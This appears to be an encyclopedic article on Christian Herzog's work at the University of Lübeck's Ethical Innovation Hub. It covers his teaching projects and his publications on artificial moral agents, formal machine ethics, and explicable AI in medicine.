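SERAI, short for Systems Engineering for Ethical Requirements of Artificial Intelligence, brought Herzog closer to his old field. Systems engineers break a complex product down into requirements and track each one through design and testing. Herzog and Bastian Kabuth set out to study when and how ethical demands can become such requirements. The state of Schleswig-Holstein awarded the project a grant in 2022. The Ethical Innovation Hub's *SERAI* lists the total as €346,000, including €320,000 for the Hub.

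This project is in some tension with the argument against checklists, since an engineer can simply tick off a requirement such as "the error rate must stay below 2% in every age group". The plan addresses this by comparing an ideal form of ethical reflection with what requirements management can handle, and suggesting extra process steps to cover the difference. The intended results were a free report with guidelines, a method for medical technology companies and teaching materials.

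Herzog also mentors companies at Gateway 49, a start-up accelerator. The aim, according to the Ethical Innovation Hub's *Ethical Innovation Mentoring*, is to prepare start-ups in Schleswig-Holstein to deal with ethical issues. This is the easiest way to apply the Hub's method and perhaps the most promising, because a company that has barely begun its product can still change it.

### Teaching

Herzog's prize-winning seminar had brought ethics to engineering students before the Hub existed. At the Hub he turned to challenge-based learning, in which students work on an open, real-world problem and learn the theory as they need it. In one version, students looked for the ethical issues raised by autonomous ferries and cargo ships.

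His main partner in this was Gunter Bombaerts, who teaches engineering ethics at Eindhoven University of Technology. Two of their joint publications from 2022 appear in the Ethical Innovation Hub's *Ethical Innovation Letter 01/2022* (2022). One is a practical guide to the method, written with Blank, Preiß, Sonar and Nele-Alena Leinweber, and the other compares three European courses. Herzog also kept working on technical teaching, and in the same year he, Rostalski and two others published a paper on teaching estimation and control with probabilistic graphical models, the family of diagrams that includes factor graphs.

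The Hub's Virtual Ethical Innovation Lectures are open to the public. Herzog describes them in *A Virtual Ethical Innovation Lecture as a Resource* as short online talks for newcomers to the subject, each with a discussion, a recording and a written summary. The 2020–21 programme ranged from the Swiss railways' app for barrier-free travel information to standards for trustworthy AI. Bernd Stahl spoke about AI ecosystems in January 2023, the year before he published on the subject with Herzog and Blank.

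Other events were for the people of Lübeck. In April 2021 Herzog and Professor Beyerlein, a colleague from Lübeck's technical university, launched a public series called "Machines and Morals", the title of Herzog's 2018 event. Three evenings at St. Petri in summer 2022 covered climate, the body and culture.

The newest teaching project is Life Labs, which links the university's research laboratories so that students can learn through research. The Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education (Stiftung Innovation in der Hochschullehre) funds it. The Hub's part is to develop and test ways of building ethical reflection into this teaching and study how digital courses change the way future professionals deal with patients. The University of Lübeck's *Wissenschaftlicher Mitarbeiterin (m/w/d)* (2025) advertised a part-time research post for this work from January 2026 to the end of 2029, with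 a possible extension to September 2031 if an interim evaluation goes well.

### Posts held now

Herzog's professorship began on 1 June 2023. It is one of twelve new AI professorships that Schleswig-Holstein funds, according to the Ethical Innovation Hub's *Ethical Innovation Letter 2/2023* (2023). He was due to give his inaugural lecture that November.

He still headed the Hub in November 2025, when the University of Lübeck advertised the Life Labs post and another in *Wissenschaftliche/r Mitarbeiter/in (m/w/d)* (2025). The second is a full-time post from April 2026 to March 2030 for a researcher who bridges engineering and the humanities. Some of the staff have changed. Deniz Sarikaya, who trained in mathematics and philosophy, was due to join as a postdoctoral researcher in July 2024.

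His other roles are less certain. He joined the state government's expert council on AI and society in June 2020, and his Ethical Innovation Hub profile gave no end date in December 2025. But the profile's latest entry is from 2023, so it is poor evidence that he is still a member. The only source for his fellowship in the Young Academy of the Hamburg academy of sciences is The Org, a website that collects staff profiles, which listed the fellowship as current in March 2025.

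The university's research portal lists Herzog's papers, even the 2019 concept paper, under its Center for Artificial Intelligence (ZKIL). This suggests an affiliation but doesn't confirm membership. The evidence for his membership in the precision medicine research cluster is stronger, because the cluster's website listed him as a full member in June 2026.

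## Main publications on machine ethics and medical AI, 2019–2026

Herzog's 2020 Leeds dissertation is titled *Should Ethics be Formalized? – And if So, What for?*, according to his University of Lübeck staff page. Formalizing ethics means writing moral principles in logic or code, so that people can check them for consistency or a machine can apply them. Two journal papers from early 2021 came out of his research for the degree, according to the web page for *What's wrong with formalising ethics for AI*, a podcast interview with him. One is about machines that make moral judgements, and the other is about formal ethics itself. Both deal with obstacles to the goals of machine ethics, according to the University of Lübeck's *Two new articles by Christian Herzog available as open access*.

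### Moral replicas and moral calculators

An artificial moral agent is a machine built to make or support moral judgements. Supporters hope that such machines will reason better than people do, or at least teach us how human morality works. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) found the usual arguments for building them, such as safety and public trust, unconvincing. In *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents*, Herzog (2021) does not dispute most of this critique but finds its response to those two hopes inadequate. He writes that the response relies on doubts about whether moral truths exist or can be known, which doesn't rule out that the machines would teach us something. His own concern is what happens during development, when companies start selling early versions.

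Herzog uses two thought experiments. In one, the head of a company buys a "moral replica", a software assistant that decides as she would, and has it manage branches of the business. She gains what he calls "moral efficiency", meaning that more decisions per week follow her personal moral code. The software only has to copy her moral judgments, whether or not they are right.

The other thought experiment is a "moral calculator", which helps people think through a moral problem but doesn't act. Herzog thinks the comparison with a pocket calculator fails, though he cites evidence that students who had special instruction with calculators got better at mental arithmetic. Anyone can redo a sum by hand because arithmetic has agreed rules, but people disagree about morals, so a systematic error in a moral calculator would be hard to spot. Some proposed versions would also gather their own facts,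 and users would rarely have time to check whether these were the relevant ones.

He draws three risks from this:

- Replicas would reinforce social inequality. A human manager may care about the environment and push back against the boss, but a replica won't, and it may cost a fraction of the salary.
- Calculators would narrow moral thought. If very many people use the same limited product to save time, they will stop questioning whatever it leaves out.
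- People would lose interest in a moral agent's interior, meaning its intentions, feelings and character. Some machine ethicists already define moral agency by outputs alone.

The narrowing would work through intuition. Herzog follows the view that moral intuitions grow out of earlier reasoning, so that someone who has thought hard about honesty a few times can later recognise a bad lie at once. People with moral calculators would still form intuitions, but everyone's would come from the same software. In an example he adapts from two advocates of such devices, the device finds the greenest way to throw away a disposable coffee cup, and the user never asks whether to use disposable cups at all. The narrowing would occur only if uniform products dominated the market, people used them for efficiency, and the devices crowded out conversation about moral questions. Herzog concedes that the last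 condition is speculation.

He also expects a "race to the ethical bottom", in which developers look for the most profitable decision just within the law, whereas morality often requires staying as far from the legal limit as possible. Regulation could also do harm, since a standard that fixed one moral framework for all machines would cut short a debate that philosophers haven't finished. He still wants rules, and suggests a moratorium on practical use until citizens, politicians and scientists have worked them out. Research could continue as long as researchers document the limits of their methods.

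The evidence that anyone would buy a moral replica is thin. It is mostly press articles about robot managers and a survey by the software company Oracle, in which half of the workers said they had already taken automated managerial advice. Herzog admits that writing about risks is always speculative, and adds that the promised benefits are too.

### Would better machines remove the risks?

The word "premature" in the title suggests that the problem is temporary. Herzog doesn't define maturity exactly, but his premature machines fall somewhere between those that merely stay within moral limits and those that can justify their own decisions. One of his examples is the language model GPT-3. Chatbots have improved greatly since GPT-3, so it matters whether his argument depends on their performing poorly.

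The inequality argument applies even to a perfect replica, which would entrench its owner's power more effectively than a clumsy one, since a clumsy one might make mistakes that somebody notices. A machine that refused immoral orders would be safer, but it wouldn't be the product the customer wanted.

As Herzog puts it, the argument about narrowing depends on immaturity. He grants that a moral calculator might help people, but only if developers could build in the correct way of assisting "right from the start". This seems too strict, because even a flawed chatbot can widen its user's thinking by presenting arguments they have never heard. But a more capable machine is not necessarily more neutral. According to *Limitations of Computational Morality*, recent ChatGPT models give rather utilitarian answers, which judge actions by their effect on overall welfare, and this may guide people's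 moral judgement without their noticing.

Better machines would probably worsen the disregard for a moral agent's interior. Some researchers favour a "moral Turing test", which a machine passes by giving a convincing illusion of moral behaviour. Its defenders can object that we only ever see other people's behaviour too. Herzog replies that we use that behaviour to judge someone's character, which then tells us what to expect from them in new situations. The better a machine gets at the test, the easier it becomes to skip judging its character. The word "premature" therefore understates the paper's argument, because two of the three risks it describes would remain even with excellent machines.

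### Formal ethics and moral understanding

The other 2021 paper, on formal ethics and inclusive moral deliberation, makes an argument that also applies to mature machines. Herzog borrows the philosopher Alison Hills's distinction between knowing that an act is wrong and understanding why. A reliable expert can give you the knowledge, but understanding takes practice, as learning to drive does. Herzog holds that moral progress requires such understanding to spread through society, and that people acquire it by taking part in moral debate.

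Herzog takes his ideal of debate from Jürgen Habermas. In such a debate, everyone affected takes part with an equal chance to contribute, participants can empathise with one another, and the outcome depends only on the better argument. Following Michel Foucault, he adds that real debates always involve power. He argues that formal ethics falls short of this ideal because it excludes people who can't read the formalism, its advocates tend to treat emotion as a source of error, and the companies that write the code end up deciding for everyone else.

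One of his targets is a proposal by Kyle Bogosian for machines that have to act although moral theories disagree. The machine scores each action under each theory and weights the scores by credence, the probability that the theory gives the right answer:

value of an action = c₁ · v₁ + c₂ · v₂

Suppose action A scores 10 and action B scores 2 under a theory with a credence of 60%, while A scores −20 and B scores 1 under a rival theory with a credence of 40%. Then A is worth 6 − 8 = −2 and B is worth 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6, so the machine picks B. If the first credence rises to 75%, A is worth 2.5 and B is worth 1.75, so the machine picks A. The moral judgement lies in choosing these numbers. Herzog thinks such a formula can at best encode a consensus that people have reached elsewhere, and that it tends to hide what they are deciding. This criticism is partly fair, but an explicit number is also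 easier to challenge than a vague appeal to good judgement.

His main real-world case is Tesla. The company announced that from 2016 all its cars would have the hardware needed for autonomous driving, probably before any national government agency had published ethical guidelines on the subject. At the time of the paper, Tesla could change the behaviour of more than a million cars with a software update, and the details were a company secret. Herzog concedes that formal ethics didn't create this power. This weakens the example, because a carmaker whose engineers discussed ethics only in ordinary language would have the same control over its fleet.

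Herzog considers the objection that delaying self-driving cars leads to more deaths. He answers that even if accidents fall overall, some road users may face much greater risk than before, and that the public should decide whether to accept this trade-off. He also considers the objection that it is already moral progress if devices make people behave better. His reply depends on a definition of progress that includes understanding, and he says that fully defending this definition is beyond the scope of the paper. People who suffer less harm because others obey their devices might reasonably not care about the definition.

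Herzog answers the question in his dissertation's title by concluding that formal ethics is fine for helping people debate, training them in ethical reflection, and implementing a consensus that the public has reached and can keep challenging.

### Explicable AI in medicine

Herzog's work on medical AI began with a 2019 conference paper on the opacity of machine learning. A system is opaque when people can't tell why it produced a particular output. A large neural network, for instance, contains millions of adjustable numbers, and even its developers can't tell from them why it made a diagnosis.

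Interpretability and explicability are easy to confuse. An interpretable or "white-box" model has workings that a person can follow, as with the factor graphs Herzog had used as an engineer. Explicability, a term he takes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, covers both intelligibility and accountability. *Ethical-legal implications of AI-powered healthcare in critical perspective* reduces it to the questions of how the system works and who is responsible for the way it works.

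Herzog's December 2021 comment *On the risk of confusing interpretability with explicability* argues that a model can be interpretable without being explicable. For example, an engineer can follow a factor graph, but a doctor on a ward probably can't. Developers of black-box systems can use ready-made software to generate explanations afterwards, so an opaque system may look clearer to its users than a transparent one. Herzog therefore calls for research on tools that make white-box models equally convenient.

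The fullest statement of his position is Herzog (2022), in *On the Ethical and Epistemological Utility of Explicable AI in Medicine*. His opponent there is the attitude that "whatever heals is right", on which a system that improves patients' health needs no further justification. He argues that explanations help in two ways. In the consultation, a doctor who can see the grounds for a recommendation can disagree with it, or look with the patient for a treatment that fits the patient's life. Over the longer term, explanations connect medical practice with research, because doctors can compare a system's grounds with what they see in their patients. (Anyone citing the article should take care with the publication list of the Institute for Electrical Engineering in Medicine, where its BibTeX entry contains the data of the paper on artificial moral agents. It is article 50 in volume 35, issue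 2, of *Philosophy & Technology*.)

Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine*, mention a melanoma recognition system whose decisions were swayed by the ink that surgeons draw on skin. A dermatologist might photograph a mole that a colleague has circled, and such a system might recommend removing it. If the system gives only a score, she can follow it or ignore it. If it also highlights the part of the picture that counted most, and this is the ink, she has a reason to reject the recommendation. She can clean the skin, take a new picture and examine the mole herself. If the mole looks regular and hasn't changed since last year, she might suggest another check in three months and explain to the patient why she disagrees with the system.

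The explanation shows only that this recommendation is poor evidence, not that the mole is harmless. Such a picture also shows where the system found its evidence but not why it mattered, so the dermatologist would have learned little if it had highlighted the mole itself.

Emanuele Ratti, a philosopher in Linz, replied to Herzog in the same year. He accepts the idea of explicable AI as an "explanatory interface" between system and doctor, and extends it to science in general. He distinguishes a tool's effect from its purpose. An electric screwdriver turns screws, but its purpose may be to help someone hang pictures. Google's LYNA system labels images of lymph nodes as cancerous or not, but its purpose is to help a pathologist reach a diagnosis, which also involves interviews, examinations and other tests. The label alone doesn't achieve that purpose, but if the interface shows which parts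 of the slide led to the label, the pathologist can connect it with the rest of the evidence.

According to Ratti, explanations fit an AI tool into the wider practice around it, in laboratories as well as hospitals. This refines and clarifies Herzog's claim. But Ratti describes what explanations could do, and notes that there has been little discussion of how to judge their quality.

### Is accuracy enough?

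Many people in this debate think proven accuracy can be enough. The philosopher Alex John London points out that many medical treatments work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin long before anyone knew its mechanism, and the mechanism of lithium is still unclear. Defenders of unexplained AI also compare it to clinical guidelines and to diagnoses that doctors reach by excluding the alternatives. They support its use as one source of evidence for a doctor, not automated decisions, and complain that critics often confuse the two.

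Part of this dispute is empirical. Suppose an opaque system gets 920 of 1,000 diagnoses right and an explicable one gets 900. If the explanations allow doctors to correct 25 errors but also lead them to overrule 10 correct answers, the total is 915, still below the opaque system's 920. If they wrongly overrule only 3, the total is 922. The effect of explanations therefore has to be tested, and they don't always help, since people sometimes get worse at spotting a model's large mistakes when they can see how it works.

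Accuracy is hard to prove, however, partly because a medical AI system, unlike aspirin, can become less accurate when a hospital buys a new scanner. The survey by Petersen and colleagues, with Herzog as the last of eleven authors, is the technical counterpart to his philosophical papers. Besides the melanoma system, Petersen and colleagues list a pneumonia detector that performed poorly on X-rays from other sites, and a system that diagnosed hip fractures mainly from patient traits and hospital routines, almost regardless of the X-ray. They also cite clinical prediction models whose performance developers had widely exaggerated because of bad evaluation methods.

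The survey covers four requirements:

- safety, robustness and reliability;
- privacy and security;
- transparency and explainability;
- fairness and non-discrimination.

Petersen and colleagues show that existing law requires all of these, though often without specifying exactly what a developer must do. They recommend large and representative datasets, the use of medical knowledge in building models, inherently transparent models, and tests on data unlike the training data. Federated learning can help with the datasets by letting hospitals train a model together without pooling their patients' records. The researchers don't give precise instructions because they regard none of the problems as solved.

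It also leaves out systems that keep learning in use, the involvement of patients in development, and whether anyone should build a given system at all. It assumes that somebody has already made that decision responsibly. Herzog's own papers are largely about that decision.

Freyer and colleagues (2024) read the European Union's AI Act as requiring medical decision support to be explainable, either by design or through explanations added afterwards, but they note that ethicists have not agreed on this requirement.

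### From usefulness to justice

The case for explicability so far rests on its good effects. Some critics conclude that it can't be an ethical principle in its own right, because it only serves the four traditional principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and being just. Adams (2023), in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, answers that a subordinate role doesn't disqualify it. In some cases, accuracy also seems insufficient. *"Just" accuracy?* (2022) argues that procedural fairness demands explainability when AI allocates scarce medical resources. A patient who doesn't get the treatment wants to know why, and being told that the system is usually right does little to explain the decision.

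Herzog (2022) goes further in this direction in *Inexplicable AI in Medicine as a Form of Epistemic Oppression*. Epistemic exclusion means shutting people out of the processes by which knowledge is made and used. Herzog relies on the American philosopher Kristie Dotson, who distinguishes three orders of epistemic oppression. In the first, people share adequate concepts but apply them unfairly, as when a doctor doesn't believe a woman's report of pain. In the second, the shared concepts have a gap, so patients can't make others understand an illness that has no name yet. In the third, the whole accepted way of producing knowledge is inadequate and resists correction. Dotson holds that this third kind can't be reduced to social or political oppression, so a fairer distribution of power wouldn't remove it by itself.

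Herzog argues that inexplicable AI can, under certain conditions, amount to exclusion of the third order, because it severely hinders decisions that doctors share with patients or other professions. For example, a system that takes in only scans and blood values leaves out a patient's idea of a good life, and without an explanation neither the patient nor the doctor can tell what is missing. He understands health in the broad sense of the World Health Organization's constitution, which includes mental and social well-being. He thinks short-term benefits should not outweigh the long-term promise of medicine centred on the individual patient.

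Herzog's claim that the exclusion is "also wrong in itself" changes the debate. If so, using a more accurate black box still involves a wrong, even if the benefits are sometimes large enough to justify it. But it is a big step from opacity to oppression, because doctors can ask patients what they want, or fail to, whether or not their tool is explained. A lot depends on the "certain conditions" and on how a hospital uses the system.

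Some automated systems score a patient's risk of misusing opioid painkillers. According to *Automated opioid risk scores* (2023), a more attentive doctor isn't enough to protect a patient from injustice when these scores are used, because doctors themselves depend on the systems for what they know. A patient who disputes the score therefore has no independent authority to turn to.

In *Relational Ethics and Structural Epistemic Injustice of AI in Medicine*, Herzog and Branford (2025) argue that AI-based decision support, whether or not it is explicable, risks excluding both patients and medical staff from processes that good medicine needs. They take a relational approach, examining the connections between patients, staff and researchers as well as individual decisions. A decision support system stands between these groups and affects what knowledge they share, so a patient's values, assumptions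 about good health, or ways of living with a disease may be lost. Herzog and Branford call the exclusion structural, meaning that it doesn't require a prejudiced doctor, and they want developers to take inclusion into account from a system's conception onwards. They also hold that patients have "epistemic privilege" about their own lives, as Herzog does in his work with Blank on ethics platforms.

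Herzog and Branford also dispute the idea that doctors will soon have an epistemic obligation to use AI tools. The argument for this obligation is that if a tool diagnoses more accurately than a doctor, a doctor who ignores it is knowingly working with worse evidence. They challenge the claim that these tools are the state of the art in diagnosis, and perhaps even in planning therapy, and that doctors must therefore conform to them.

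Their challenge is most convincing for therapy. A system that maximises five-year survival might recommend aggressive chemotherapy to an 80-year-old who would prefer a good last year at home, and predicting survival more accurately wouldn't make that the right advice. The challenge is much less convincing for narrow questions, such as whether a scan shows a fracture. If a tool has proved accurate on similar patients, it is hard to see why a doctor should be free not to look at the result, although she can still disagree with it.
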